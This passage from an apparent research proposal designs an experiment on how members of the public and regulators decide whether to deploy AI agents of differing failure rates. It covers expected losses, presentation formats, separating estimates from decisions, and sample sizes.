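| True failure rate | Expected loss over three months | Better choice by expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $9 million | Deploy |
| 1 in 10,000 | $90 million | Delay |
| 1 in 1,000 | $900 million | Delay |

The break-even rate is 1 in 30,000. A participant who deploys the middle agent is choosing as if its failure rate were less than a third of the true rate, and one who delays the first agent is choosing as if its failure rate were more than three times the true rate. Using several rates also shows whether people respond to the risk at all. A format that made everyone delay all three agents would look cautious but wouldn't help people tell a dangerous agent from a fairly safe one.

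Participants in the random-transcript group should each receive their own draw, because the experiment is partly testing the effect of bad luck in the draw. If 150 people each read five transcripts from the middle agent, there is only a 7% chance that any of them sees a failure, and they will probably treat all three agents alike. In the simulation group, people should be free to stop when they like, and the researchers should record how many tasks each person ran.

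Researchers should measure estimates separately from decisions. In *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making*, Oral, Dragicevic and colleagues (2023) showed people the same charts but asked some which of five options was best and others which they would choose. The first experiment was inconclusive. In the second, the choices were slightly more accurate than the judgements, the opposite of what earlier work had suggested. The difference was small, but it is a reason not to assume that a format that improves estimates will also improve decisions.

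Oral and colleagues used separate groups partly because asking for a judgement first might change a later decision. In the proposed experiment, people could make all three decisions before estimating how many times each agent would fail in a million tasks. Their decisions might still affect their estimates, so another group could give estimates without deciding anything.

About 150 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of 15 percentage points between two formats in the share of people who choose to deploy. A standard test would detect a difference between 25% and 40% about 80% of the time, and a difference of the same size between shares close to a half about 75% of the time. Six groups of this size need 900 people and allow 15 comparisons between pairs of formats. Correcting for all 15 would raise the requirement to about 270 people per group. The researchers could avoid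 this by naming one main comparison in advance, such as the percentage against the failure-enriched sample.

It would be easy to recruit 900 members of the public for the proposed test, but probably impossible to recruit 900 regulators. Bosetti and colleagues had about 72 policymakers per format at one of the world's largest gatherings of climate officials, and with groups that small the test would reliably detect only differences of about 23 points or more. A practical plan would be to test all six formats on the public first, then the two most promising on about 300 officials from several countries.
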